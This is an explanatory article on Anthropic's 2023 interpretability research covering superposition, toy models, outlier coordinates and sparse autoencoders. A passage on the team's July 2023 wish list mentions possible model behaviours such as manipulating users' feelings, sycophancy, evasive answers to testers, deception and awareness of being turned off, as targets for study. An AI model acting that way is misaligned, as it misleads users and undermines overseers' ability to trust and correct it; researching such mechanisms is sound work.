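# Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread in 2023 and "Towards Monosemanticity"

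## The problem of superposition and what the team published in 2023

The Transformer Circuits Thread is a website where the interpretability team at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude language models, publishes its research. Interpretability is the study of what goes on inside a trained neural network. The team works on mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out, part by part, the procedure that training has encoded in a network's weights. The site started in December 2021 and is modelled on the Circuits thread, an earlier series of articles on image-recognition networks in the online journal Distill. The site's aim is to turn transformers, the networks behind modern language models, "into human-understandable computer programs".

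In 2023 the thread carried seven publications:

- 5 January: Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023), in *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, studied how small networks overfit their training data.
- 16 March: Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, asked why some coordinates inside transformers stand out when theory gives them no special role.
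- 4 May: Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, separated two ideas that share one name.
- 24 May: Olah (2023), in *Interpretability Dreams*, described what the team hoped to build in the long run.
- 24 May: Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2023) for May collected short research notes, most of them about superposition.
- 18 July: Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2023) for July added three more notes, one of them a list of features that would matter for safety.
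- 4 October: Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, extracted thousands of features from a small language model.

Most of this work concerns the problem that networks seem to store more concepts than they have neurons, so examining neurons one at a time does not reveal the concepts.

### Neurons, features and superposition

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. Inside a transformer, each token has a list of numbers called the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. Attention layers move information between tokens, while an MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer handles each token separately. The MLP layer computes many weighted sums of the numbers in the stream, applies an activation function called a ReLU that replaces negative results with zero, and adds weighted sums of what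 remains back into the stream. Each of the intermediate sums is a neuron, and its value after the ReLU is the neuron's activation. The model in the October paper has 512 neurons in its only MLP layer, so the layer's state at a given token is described by 512 numbers, or a point in a space with 512 axes.

The obvious way to understand such a layer is to find out what each neuron responds to. This works for some neurons, such as those in the vision network InceptionV1 that respond to curves at a particular angle. But many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. Bricken and colleagues mention an InceptionV1 neuron that fires for the faces of cats and the fronts of cars, and one in their own small model that fires for academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Neurons in language models are usually polysemantic. When researchers had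 GPT-4 write short explanations for some 307,000 neurons of the older model GPT-2, the explanations captured more than half the variance for only 5,203 of them, a figure cited in the 2024 forum post *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity*. A neuron that responds to one thing is monosemantic, hence the title of the October paper.

The team therefore prefers to analyze networks in terms of features, which are properties of the input that the network represents. It takes each feature to be a direction in activation space. The classic evidence comes from word embeddings, the vectors that language models assign to words. Subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a vector near "queen", as if one direction stood for gender and another for royalty. If feature *i* has direction *W*ᵢ and is present to degree *x*ᵢ, the activation vector is the sum *x*₁*W*₁ + *x*₂*W*₂ + … A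 monosemantic neuron is the special case in which a feature's direction runs along one axis. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) suggests that features are likely to be directions because networks consist mostly of weighted sums, and because a neuron in the next layer can pick out a feature in a single step if that feature is a direction.

Defining a feature is harder. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions. The first, "any function of the input", includes arbitrary mixtures such as *cat + car*. The second, "any property a human can understand", excludes properties that a network might discover before people do. They leaned towards the third, "a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron", but admitted that it is slightly circular. In May 2023 the team acknowledged in its *Circuits Updates* that "we don't really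 know what a 'feature' is" and that the common idea of features as directions "isn't known to be true".

Even if features are directions, no set of axes in the residual stream is special. If the stream's coordinates are rotated and the weights around it are adjusted to match, the model computes exactly what it did before. In an MLP layer, the ReLU acts on each neuron's value separately, which makes the neuron axes special. Elhage and colleagues call this a privileged basis. It encourages features to line up with neurons during training, but the existence of polysemantic neurons suggests that something also works against this alignment.

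Their candidate explanation is superposition, in which the network stores more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons. A space of *n* dimensions can hold only *n* mutually perpendicular directions, but if the angles may differ slightly from 90 degrees, the number of directions that fit grows exponentially with *n*. The features then interfere with each other, because one active feature looks like faint activity in others. This interference is small when features are sparse, meaning rarely active, because they seldom occur together. Many properties of text are very sparse. Elhage and colleagues use themselves as an example, since language models have information about several of them even though their names presumably appear far less than once in a million tokens.

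The 2022 paper demonstrated the effect in networks small enough to check completely. Each input *x* had *n* artificial features, each zero with probability *S* and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. A network had to compress the input into *m* < *n* numbers, *h* = *Wx*, and then rebuild it as *x′* = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*h* + *b*). The error measure gave some features more weight than others. With five features, two dimensions and no sparsity, the network represented the two most important features in perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity it kept four, in two pairs of opposite directions. At 90% it kept all five, arranged as the corners of a pentagon.

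A network can use superposition to store two features in a single number, *h* = *x*₁ − *x*₂, and recover them as ReLU(*h*) and ReLU(−*h*). If only the first is active, at 0.7, this gives 0.7 and 0, which is exactly right. Recovery fails only when both features are active. At 90% sparsity that happens in 1% of inputs, whereas discarding the second feature would cause an error in 10%. Without the ReLU, the second output would be −0.7 instead of 0, and a purely linear network never gains by storing more features than it has dimensions.

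To test whether networks can compute in superposition as well as store features in it, Elhage and colleagues trained networks to take absolute values. Without superposition, this takes two neurons per feature, because |*x*| = ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*), so 40 neurons would serve 20 features. Given 100 sufficiently sparse features, a 40-neuron network represented more than 40 of them and still approximated the function usefully. Every neuron was monosemantic when the features were dense and highly polysemantic when they were very sparse. At intermediate sparsity, the network had both kinds of neuron, much as real networks do. Elhage and colleagues took this as a hint that trained networks noisily simulate much larger, sparser ones. They also wrote that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

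Polysemantic neurons are an observation, and superposition is one explanation for them. *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* lists others. A network might have fewer features than neurons but represent them in directions that don't line up with individual neurons. It might also need neurons that combine features to do a calculation. For example, a small network can multiply *x* by *y* by approximating the squares of *x* + *y* and *x* − *y* and taking the difference. Its neurons will then look polysemantic to anyone searching for *x* and *y*. The post still attributes a substantial part of the polysemanticity researchers see to superposition.

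Elhage and colleagues saw three ways to deal with superposition, if it is real. The first is to build models without it, for instance by penalising activity during training. This was easy in the toy networks, but the researchers expected it to reduce the performance of a practical model considerably. The second is to leave the model unchanged and recover the features afterwards by dictionary learning, which searches for a large set of directions such that each activation vector is close to a weighted sum of a few of them. The third combines the two, changing the model just enough to make the recovery easier. By May 2023 the team had settled on dictionary learning. Its early attempts gave directions that "suggest simple hypotheses on inspection", but the researchers were not yet persuaded that these were the basic units of the model rather than just a convenient way of looking at it.

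### Composition against superposition

People often asked the team how superposition relates to "distributed representation", an old idea in neuroscience and neural-network research that a pattern across many neurons, rather than a single neuron, represents each thing. In his note of 4 May, Chris Olah, an Anthropic co-founder and the corresponding author of the team's papers, answered that the term covers two competing strategies. His examples, borrowed from a 1989 paper by the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe, use neurons that are either on or off to represent four shapes in four colours, or 16 possible objects.

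A local code has 16 neurons, one for "red triangle", one for "red square" and so on, which makes it wasteful but very flexible. It can represent a red circle and a blue square at once by switching on two neurons. A neuron in the next layer can only add up weighted inputs and compare the total with a threshold, but with this code that is enough to respond to any selection of objects, such as black circles and white triangles but not black triangles or white circles. It can also respond to everything red by adding up the four red neurons. Olah therefore warns that a researcher who trained a linear probe (a simple classifier that predicts some property from a layer's activations) would find "red" in this code, although no part of the code is a red feature.

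A compositional code needs eight neurons, four for colours and four for shapes, and a red triangle activates two of them. Selecting everything red now takes one connection. Selecting red triangles takes two connections and a threshold reached only when both neurons are active. The odd selection above is impossible. "Black" plus "circle" and "white" plus "triangle" would each have to pass the threshold, while "black" plus "triangle" and "white" plus "circle" would each have to stay below it, but both pairs of totals have the same sum. The code also fails to distinguish some pairs of objects, since a red circle with a blue square activates the same four neurons as a blue circle with a red square. Neuroscientists call this the binding problem, and Elhage and colleagues say that their work does not address it. The code's advantages are that whatever the next layer learns about "red" applies to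 every shape, and that a researcher can understand the code by understanding its eight parts.

Four neurons are enough for a dense code, because four on-off units have 2⁴ = 16 patterns and each object can have its own. A later neuron can still recognise one exact pattern, but it generally cannot pick out a colour or a shape, because the patterns for the four red objects, for example, need not have anything in common. The code also cannot represent something in between, such as a purple square with rounded corners.

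Olah argues that Thorpe's eight-neuron code saves neurons by composition and his four-neuron code by superposition, and that the two strategies compete for the same space. He objects to the usual reading, which places Thorpe's examples on a single scale from local to distributed. A set of *m* on-off neurons has 2ᵐ possible patterns. If *n* features can occur in any combination, the code needs 2ⁿ different patterns, so *n* cannot exceed *m*. If the features never occur together, each needs only one pattern, so *m* neurons can represent as many as 2ᵐ features. A network therefore cannot get the full benefit of both strategies, although people often describe distributed representations as if it could.

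Sparsity allows a compromise. Eight neurons have 256 patterns, and single coloured shapes use only 16 of them, so a network could store something else in the rest. Similarly, if at most three of 1,000 features are ever active together, they form about 167 million combinations, and 28 on-off neurons have enough patterns to represent them all. If the features could combine freely, the network would need 1,000 such neurons. Recovering the features from these patterns takes a nonlinear step. The saving is also smaller in a setting like that of the toy models, where each feature has a fixed chance of being active, so adding features means more of them are active at once. Elhage and colleagues calculate that the number of features in that setting can grow only in proportion to the number of neurons, with more features per neuron when the features are sparser.

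Thorpe's remaining code is a compromise of this sort. Colours share one group of neurons and shapes share another. For example, neurons A and B together mean green, and D and E together mean square. Each neuron is polysemantic because it helps represent a few colours or a few shapes, but each combination represents only one colour or shape. The team suspects that language models have this structure, with activations that vary by degree instead of being on or off. Olah offered the note informally, did not claim the distinction was new, and asked readers to send him earlier work that had drawn it.

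### What the team hoped to build

*Interpretability Dreams* explains the purpose of the work on superposition, largely by quoting the team's earlier papers. Olah defends studying single features and weights, even though people want to know how entire models behave, because searching from the top down misleads. For example, if someone guesses that an image classifier contains a dog-head detector and trains a linear probe to find it, the probe will succeed a layer too early. At that layer the network has detectors for snouts, fur and eyes but has not yet combined them, and those parts already predict a dog head very well. Claims about a circuit (a few features and the weights that connect them) are much narrower, but if the circuit is small enough, researchers can check them almost as they would check mathematics. Mathematicians and programmers likewise have a lower level, axioms or machine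 instructions, that they rarely work in but can go down to when they need to know whether something is true.

Large language models have millions of neurons and probably many more features. Splitting activations into features turns an exponentially large space into a list, but the list may be too long for anyone to read. Olah hopes that the features in it are organized in some larger structure. In vision networks, features often form families that differ in one variable, such as the angle of a curve, and the weights between families follow the same pattern. The team had also seen language-model neurons that respond to a given token in a given language, which looks like a simple family with two variables. On a larger scale, vision networks designed with separate branches tend to gather similar neurons in the same branch, and a small experiment found a similar grouping in the weights of networks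 without branches. Nearly all of this evidence comes from vision models. Olah's explanation is that superposition hides such structure in language models. This is plausible, but it also means that the case for finding the structure there rested mostly on analogy.

Universality, the appearance of similar features in separately trained models, would make each discovery more useful because it would apply to other models too. Olah repeated a comparison from 2020, that there would be little point in studying cells in general if every species had cells with entirely different organelles. He thought universality would probably hold at least in part. He also hoped to find links between small mechanisms and the behaviour of whole models. Induction heads, attention components that continue a sequence seen earlier in the text, already provided one such link, since their formation causes a visible bump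 in a model's training curve. He speculated that circuits of this kind, and their dependence on one another, might explain why models improve so regularly with size.

Another way to handle scale is to have AI do the analysis. That same month, researchers at OpenAI had published the experiment in which GPT-4 explained GPT-2's neurons. Olah thought there was a significant chance that this approach would turn out to be very important, and said the team would embrace it if it proved the best. He still preferred human analysis, partly as a matter of taste. He likened automated interpretability to the computer proof of the four-colour theorem, which no human can follow. He was more concerned about trust. If people rely on an AI to audit the safety of AI, they need grounds to trust the auditor, and many ways around that problem would make interpretability fail in the same circumstances as other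 safety methods. The team has since moved a good way towards automation. RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, an automatic relay of the site's announcements, lists a July 2025 note on AI agents that carry out safety audits and a May 2026 paper in which the researchers trained Claude to translate its internal state into ordinary language.

The long-term goal is to be able to make claims such as "a model will never lie". Machine learning normally measures average performance on familiar kinds of input, but a claim with "never" in it covers the worst case on any input. Olah suggests that a complete set of features would give researchers something finite to check. Elhage and colleagues had noted in 2022 that any model that represents the world well will also represent deception, so researchers would have to show that deception features play no part in certain circuits, rather than that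 no such features exist. The set would also have to be complete, which is a far stronger requirement than finding many features that make sense. Olah calls the idea "vague, highly speculative" and says the whole direction has a significant chance of failing.

In July Olah and his colleague Adam Jermyn made the target more concrete with a list of what they would most like to find in a language model. It starts with hypothetical mechanisms:

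- high-level actions, meaning features that set off behaviour lasting many tokens;
- planning, including any representation of goals or of the effects of the model's own output;
- social reasoning, above all the use of a picture of the user's feelings to push the user towards some state;
- personas, and whatever makes a model switch from one to another;
- situational awareness, such as information about being a model, about its training, or about the possibility of being turned off.

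They also listed behaviours that people had already observed but could not explain. These include the success of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to do harmful things despite its safety training; in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from its prompt; and the success of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. Sycophancy and evasive answers to testers' prompts are on the list because they might come from reasoning towards a goal or from something much more harmless. Olah and Jermyn argue that researchers could tell which by understanding the mechanism. In July 2023 these were things to look for, and the team had found none of them. In discussing personas, they had also asked whether a model's main character might have "emotions" left over from the roles it learned to play in training. According to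 RSS Parrot, the team reported in April 2026 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 has representations of emotion concepts that causally influence what it writes.

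## Tests of the picture on small models: memorisation, privileged bases and the first updates

The toy networks of 2022 received fresh random inputs throughout training, so they had nothing to memorise. Real language models train on a finite collection of text and can reproduce parts of it word for word. If memorisation relied on something other than features stored as directions, the team's view would cover only part of what a network does. In January 2023 Henighan and colleagues therefore trained the same kind of toy network on limited data. They suspected that superposition would matter here too, because dedicating a neuron to each memorised passage would be very wasteful. Passages that never occur together can't interfere with one another, so they are well suited to sharing neurons.

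### From storing samples to storing features

The network was the one from 2022, *x′* = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*Wx* + *b*), where *h* = *Wx* is the compressed input. In the January experiments, *x* had 10,000 features, each zero with probability 0.999, and *h* had two numbers. An input therefore had about ten active features, and two inputs shared an active feature only about 1% of the time. The researchers scaled every input to length 1 and trained each network on a fixed set of *T* samples.

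They then plotted the two-dimensional space twice. One plot showed the directions the network assigned to the 10,000 features, and the other showed the points *h* to which it mapped the training samples. With few samples, the features were scattered without order, but the samples sat at the corners of a regular polygon. With many samples, five features formed a pentagon and the network largely ignored the other 9,995.

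The polygon lets the network store samples and recall them. When *h* lies at one corner, *W*ᵀ*h* is a sum of the stored samples, each weighted by how closely its corner aligns with *h*. The sample at that corner gets the largest weight and its neighbours slightly smaller ones, and the bias and the ReLU then remove all but the sample with the largest weight. With unlimited numerical precision, a network could store any number of samples this way if no two shared a feature.

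To follow the change from one arrangement to the other, Henighan and colleagues measured how much of the space each sample had to itself:

*D* = ‖*h*‖² / Σⱼ(*ĥ*·*h*ⱼ)²

Here *ĥ* is *h* scaled to length 1, and the sum runs over all the training samples, including the one being scored. A sample perpendicular to all the others scores 1, and two samples pointing in opposite directions score 1/2 each. For five samples at the corners of a pentagon with radius 1, the squared overlaps add up to 2.5, so each scores 1/2.5 = 2/5, an equal share of the two dimensions. Applying the same formula to the columns of *W* gives the dimensionality of a feature.

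In small datasets each sample had a dimensionality of 2/*T*, as expected for a polygon, and the features had almost none. In large datasets five features had a higher dimensionality than the rest, though each was noticeably below 2/5. The researchers attributed the shortfall to the other 9,995 features, whose small overlaps with these five added up. At sizes in between, the networks showed neither pattern, and their error on new data rose to a peak before falling again. This is an instance of double descent, in which error on new data can fall, rise and fall again as a model or its training set grows. The peak remained when the researchers averaged over four random datasets of each size, and it also appeared in networks with more hidden dimensions.

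Henighan and colleagues concluded that a network overfits when it treats individual samples as its features. They called this theory naive and expected it to be too simple. It still supports the wider view in one respect, because a network that had looked messy looked simple once they searched for the right kind of feature. "Overfitting" may be too harsh a word for the polygon, though. When there are fewer samples than features and the samples hardly overlap, only new data can show that the 10,000 features are the better description.

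The paper included comments from outside researchers who had repeated the work. Adam Jermyn, then an independent researcher, found the same progression with different numbers. His networks began to learn general features at 20,000 samples instead of 5,000, and their error in the middle range reached 5,000, compared with about 1.01 in the original. Neither he nor the original team could explain the discrepancy. Marius Hobbhahn, a doctoral student in Tübingen, used a tenth as many features and made each ten times as likely to be active. He also found double descent, at a tenth of the dataset size, and it reappeared when he tried other loss functions and added an extra ReLU between the layers.

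Jermyn also investigated what determines the point at which general features appear. One possibility was that memorisation breaks down because weight decay, a training setting that steadily shrinks the weights, limits how large they can grow, but changing the weight decay did not move the point. Another was that a feature has to appear several times, in different combinations, before a network can separate it from the rest. The results fitted this explanation much better. At very different levels of sparsity, networks began to learn general features once each feature had appeared about ten times in the data, though the pattern was less clean in networks with more hidden dimensions.

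In a further test, Jermyn repeated one sample within a set of 30,000. Two or three copies made no difference. With five copies, the network learned four general features instead of five, plus a direction for the repeated sample alone. Memorised and general features can therefore coexist, as they would have to in a language model that can both recite famous texts and handle new ones.

The middle range still worried the team because it might have been a counterexample to linear features in superposition. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023* (2023), Jermyn, by then at Anthropic, reported with Olah and Henighan that the behaviour there was an optimisation failure. The networks had got stuck because training in so few dimensions is difficult. When the researchers tried a range of learning rates, memorising gave the lowest training loss up to about 500,000 samples, and general features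 did better only beyond that. Memorisation changed form above roughly 1,000 samples, where overlaps between samples make exact storage impossible and the best networks store clusters of samples that share features.

This preserved the general view but changed the January account. Networks trained on roughly 10,000 to 500,000 samples had learned general features even though memorising would have fitted their training data better. So Jermyn's figure of ten appearances seems to be the point at which training happens to find the features, rather than the point at which they become the best solution.

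It is also unclear how much of this applies to real models. Henighan and colleagues named this as the most obvious open question, since they had chosen two dimensions and extremely sparse inputs to make the effect as visible as possible. Bricken and colleagues later found features for a memorised licence phrase in a small language model, which fits the theory but does not test its account of double descent.

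### Why some coordinates stand out

The residual stream has no special axes in theory, so the team expected its features to be unrelated to individual coordinates. In a stream of 1,280 numbers, a feature with a random direction would typically have only 1/√1280 of its length, or about 3%, along each coordinate. But Tim Dettmers had found that in large transformers a few coordinates reach values up to 20 times larger than any other. In March, Elhage and colleagues investigated why the theory didn't match this finding.

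"Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream" tests for special coordinates using kurtosis, which does not depend on an arbitrary cut-off. Kurtosis is the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean, divided by the square of the variance. It measures how heavy a distribution's tails are, and equals 3 for a normal distribution. One can pick a random direction in a high-dimensional space by drawing every coordinate from a normal distribution and then rescaling. If each feature has such a direction, a token's vector is a weighted sum of normal draws, so its coordinates should look normally distributed too. A kurtosis well above 3 therefore means that the axes are special. A kurtosis of 3 is weaker evidence that they are not, since features with normally distributed activations would also produce it.

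In the team's 200-million-parameter model, 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates in a typical layer sometimes exceeded 6 in absolute value, and the kurtosis was far above 3. After the researchers randomly rotated the same vectors, the kurtosis was almost exactly 3.

Elhage and colleagues first suspected layer normalisation, a step that rescales the residual stream before each layer reads it. The standard version subtracts the mean of the coordinates and gives each coordinate its own learned scale, so it treats the axes differently from other directions. They trained a model with a version that has a single scale and does not subtract the mean. The model performed just as well, and its activations had tails at least as heavy.

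Another suggestion was that a network might benefit from keeping large and small quantities in separate coordinates, because computers store numbers with limited precision. With the new normalisation, rotating all the model's weights should in theory have no effect on its output, so the researchers could test the suggestion by rotating them and measuring the loss. The loss changed by less than it did between training runs with different random seeds.

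Rounding might still matter during training, so they also trained two models with fixed random rotations between the layers and the stream. One used the same rotation everywhere, which separated the coordinates of the stream from those in which the layers computed. The other used a different rotation for every read and write. Both learned as well as the ordinary model, and in both the kurtosis of the stream was almost exactly 3. In the layers' coordinates, the heavy tails reappeared in the model with one shared rotation but nearly vanished in the model with independent rotations. The outliers therefore seem to build up when many layers work in the same coordinates, and the model does not need them to perform well.

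That left the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights. Plain gradient descent moves the weights along the gradient, whatever the axes. Adam, the usual choice for transformers, uses running averages of each weight's gradient and squared gradient to give each weight its own step size. For a gradient of (3, 1), gradient descent changes the two weights in the ratio 3 to 1, while Adam's first step changes both by about the same amount. If the axes are rotated so that one lies along the gradient, Adam's first step follows the gradient exactly, so its path depends on the choice of axes. Elhage and colleagues provisionally blamed Adam, by elimination, but allowed that some unidentified mechanism might also be involved.

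In 2024 two researchers outside Anthropic tested this directly. They trained the same 12-million-parameter model on simple children's stories, once with Adam and once with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which takes plain gradient steps on random batches of data. Excess kurtosis, which is kurtosis minus 3, rose above 100 with Adam and stayed near 0 with SGD. They trained the SGD model until its loss matched the Adam model's, which took about 16 times as many steps, so the difference in kurtosis was not due to the SGD model being less capable.

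Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *From Attention to Activation*, got a similar result with models built like GPT-2. Kurtosis was 140 with Adam, 70 with the related optimizer RMSProp and about 3 with SGD. The SGD model was the worst at predicting text, which weakens that comparison. They then made a variant of Adam that keeps its running averages in randomly rotated coordinates, and this removed the outliers without loss of performance. This is better evidence than swapping Adam for SGD, because the variant keeps the adaptive step sizes and changes only the axes.

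Adam doesn't fully explain the outliers. In 2024, *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, by He, Noci and colleagues, again found outliers with every type of normalisation tested. But when they removed the normalisation layers and made other changes to keep training stable, outliers shrank drastically even under AdamW, the version of Adam with weight decay. Elhage and colleagues had removed only the part of normalisation that depends on the axes. The remaining normalisation treats every axis alike, but it may still let the values on an axis grow, because later layers receive a rescaled vector and a huge coordinate has little effect on them.

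Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, had a practical reason to study the problem, since outliers spoil attempts to store a model's numbers in only four bits. They trained models with 1.4 billion parameters and compared Adam with Muon, an optimizer that does not adjust weights one by one:

| Training method | Excess kurtosis |
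|---|---:|
| Adam | 1,819 |
| Muon, with Adam for the embeddings | 1,575 |
| Muon throughout | 361 |
| Muon, with Adam for the embeddings, single-scale normalisation and an extra embedding projection | 0.04 |

The embeddings are the vectors that the model assigns to tokens, and the projection is a learned matrix that spreads their large values over many coordinates. With only one of the last two changes, the kurtosis was 67 or 703, depending on which change was made. So replacing Adam throughout removed most of the effect, but a substantial amount remained. The successful recipe also included single-scale normalisation, which had not helped in the 2023 experiment. It probably made no visible difference then because it removed only a smaller cause of outliers, while Adam was still producing them by itself.

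Singh (2026) clarified Adam's part in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, proving that gradient descent and Muon respect a symmetry that Adam breaks. In an attention layer, two weight matrices affect the attention scores only through their product, so rotating both together does not change what the model computes. Singh trained copies of a transformer that differed only by such rotations. The copies stayed equivalent under gradient descent but diverged at the first step under Adam, and by the end of training the products of their two matrices differed by 56%.

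*The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos, 2026) studied the most extreme activation values, which typically occur at the first token of a text. Three versions of Pythia-410m, trained from different random seeds, had no overlap in their three largest coordinates. In one version, the eventual top three were in place after about 4,000 of 143,000 training steps. The plain gradients on the weights behind these coordinates were far too weak to counteract weight decay, but Adam's rescaling made them strong enough. McClendon and colleagues could not explain why some large coordinates survive and others collapse. Extreme values at one token may also have different causes from the outliers that Elhage and colleagues counted across whole texts.

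These results support the 2023 reading that the architecture gives the residual stream no special coordinates and that training introduces them largely by accident. This is encouraging for the search for features in arbitrary directions, but it also means that we can't predict what a trained model looks like from the mathematics of its architecture alone.

### How many features, and how many heads

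Dictionary learning requires choosing how many of those directions to look for. Looking for too few misses some features, and looking for too many may split a single feature into several. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023) proposed defining features as "the simplest factorization of the activations", which would also settle how many to look for.

Dictionary learning approximates a table of activations *A* as a product *SD*, where *D* lists the directions and *S* records how active each one is in each case. The team's "total information" is the information needed to write down *S* and *D*. The researchers estimated it by sorting each matrix's entries into a 100-bin histogram and adding up how surprising each entry was, so common values added little to the total and rare ones a lot. A larger dictionary takes more information to write down, but it may allow a sparser *S*, which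 takes less. The best dictionary size should balance these two effects.

The team generated sparse synthetic vectors, randomly projected them into 32 dimensions and tried to recover them with dictionaries of many sizes. Dictionaries with the true number of features gave the best trade-offs between total information and reconstruction error. They wrote that a similar result in real data would be significant evidence that there are "real features" to find.

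By October, Bricken and colleagues had given up on total information as a guide, because on activations from a language model it generally tracked neither how interpretable the features seemed nor how sparse they were. A dictionary that used hundreds of features at a time could score better than a sparser one simply because it reconstructed the activations more accurately. The team went back to judging dictionaries by several imperfect signs, including whether the features made sense to a human reader. How many features a model has therefore remained an open question, as did the definition of a feature that was meant to come with the answer.

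The May update also extended superposition from neurons to attention heads, the units within an attention layer that each move information between tokens. Its example was the skip-trigram, a rule such as "if 0 appeared earlier and the current token is 1, predict 4". A head can follow this rule by looking back from 1 to 0 and raising the score of 4. Suppose the model must also predict 5 when 0 appeared earlier and the current token is 2. What a head writes depends on the token it looks back to, which is 0 either way, so a single head would raise the scores of both 4 and 5 in both cases. When Jermyn, Olah and Henighan trained small transformers on more of these conflicting rules than the models had heads, the models spread each rule over at least two heads, which the researchers called attention head superposition.

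In July, Jermyn and Olah, now with Tom Conerly, reported that they had worked out how a simpler model with two heads does it. One head looks at the current token and makes the prediction that would be right if 0 had appeared, such as 4 after 1 or 5 after 2. The other head looks for 0. If it finds one, it does nothing. Otherwise, it looks at the current token and writes the exact opposite of the first head's output, which cancels the prediction. Two heads can handle a large number of conflicting rules this way without error. In trained models, each head does both jobs, but for different rules.

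This is a small "if" statement rather than many features squeezed into too few dimensions, and the researchers were no longer certain that "superposition" was the right word for it. Their warning from May against studying a single head in isolation still applies. Someone who examined only the second head would see it work against correct predictions, and could easily miss that it does so only when 0 is absent.

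## How "Towards Monosemanticity" extracted features and what it found

Early attempts to build models without superposition were encouraging. In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022) trained small networks with 1,024 neurons to recover 512 sparse features from 64 numbers. At some learning rates most neurons became polysemantic, while at others almost every feature got its own neuron, and the loss was the same either way. Starting the neurons with negative biases reliably produced the monosemantic version. But by October 2023, the team had concluded that no change of architecture would make a language model fully monosemantic.

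### Why sparser neurons stayed polysemantic

Bricken and colleagues trained models whose neurons rarely fired, including models in which only one neuron could be active at a time. That limit rules out superposition, because a feature can't be a combination of neurons that never fire together. Individual neurons still responded to several unrelated things.

The researchers explained this with a model that has a single neuron, which either fires or doesn't. The input is one of four equally likely cases, A, B, C or D, and each calls for a different next token. The model is trained on cross-entropy loss, as language models usually are, so its loss is −ln *p* when it gives the correct token probability *p*. If the neuron fires only for A, the model can predict A's token with certainty, for a loss of 0. In the other three cases it can only divide its probability equally among three tokens, for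 a loss of ln 3, so the average loss is (3/4) ln 3 ≈ 0.82. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the model always has two tokens left to choose between, and its loss is ln 2 ≈ 0.69. Training therefore leads to the polysemantic neuron, because a yes-or-no signal carries more information when it splits the cases evenly.

The same reasoning applies to a large model in which one neuron fires at a time, because each neuron can still lower the loss by covering several features. The 2022 toy networks avoided the problem because Jermyn and colleagues trained them on squared error, under which monosemantic and polysemantic solutions can do equally well. But the argument assumes that neurons are scarce. With one neuron for each of the four cases, the loss would be zero and every neuron would be monosemantic.

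In November 2025, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tried a different kind of sparsity in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They forced most of a transformer's weights to be zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. They trained these models on Python code with the ordinary cross-entropy loss, then searched for the smallest part of each model that could do each of 20 simple tasks. These parts had about one-sixteenth as many connections as the corresponding parts of ordinary models with the same loss. For example, a model needed only two neurons and one attention head to decide whether a string should end with a single or a double quotation mark. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, the other distinguishes single from double, and the head carries that information to the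 end of the string.

So cross-entropy doesn't stop a model from having many neurons with clear meanings, but this does not refute the 2023 argument. Many units in the sparse models also did other jobs, especially in harder tasks, though much less than in ordinary models. Gao and colleagues suggested that a small amount of superposition might always be useful to a model, or that much wider models might get rid of it. Sparse models also take 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of the same ability, so the researchers don't expect anyone to build frontier models this way. The method may be more useful for studying small models closely. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) report that even single weights in sparse models seem to have a meaning.

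### From 512 neurons to thousands of features

Bricken and colleagues used the remaining approach, dictionary learning, on what they called "the simplest language model we profoundly don't understand", a transformer with one attention layer and one MLP layer of 512 neurons. They trained the transformer on 100 billion tokens of the Pile, a public collection of text. This is a lot for such a small model, but they hoped that long training would produce cleaner features. A one-layer model makes it easier to see what a feature does, because almost nothing comes after the MLP layer except the step that turns the residual stream into a score for each possible next token.

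The researchers then ran 40 million passages through the finished model and recorded the 512 activations at 250 tokens in each. They used about 8 billion of these vectors, each only once, to train a sparse autoencoder, a network that has to reproduce its input after passing it through a hidden layer. The hidden layer usually has more units than the model has neurons, and each unit becomes a feature. For an activation vector *x*, the autoencoder calculates:

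*f* = ReLU(*E*(*x* − *c*) + *b*)

*x′* = *Df* + *c*

The first line is the encoder, which subtracts a learned baseline *c* from the activations. Each row of the matrix *E* then gives a weighted sum of the result, and the bias *b* and the ReLU turn these sums into a list *f* of how active each feature is. The second line is the decoder, which rebuilds the activations. Each column of *D* is one feature's direction in the space of neurons. The decoder sums these directions, weighted by the values in *f*, and then adds the baseline back.

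Training minimises the average, over all the vectors, of this loss:

‖*x* − *x′*‖² + *λ*(*f*₁ + *f*₂ + …)

Minimizing the squared error makes the reconstruction accurate. The other term, called an L1 penalty, increases with the total feature activity, and the constant *λ* sets its weight. Every column of *D* must have length 1, since otherwise training could shrink the penalty just by making the directions longer and the activities smaller.

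Suppose a single feature has to reproduce the number *a*. The loss (*a* − *f*)² + *λf* is lowest at *f* = *a* − *λ*/2, or at zero if that is negative. With *λ* = 1, the penalty *λf* reduces a value of 0.4 to 0, which is how it switches off weak features. But it also reduces a value of 3 to 2.5, shrinking features that should be active. In February 2024, researchers at Anthropic wrote that this shrinkage was probably one reason their autoencoders had reproduced the model's behaviour less well than they had hoped.

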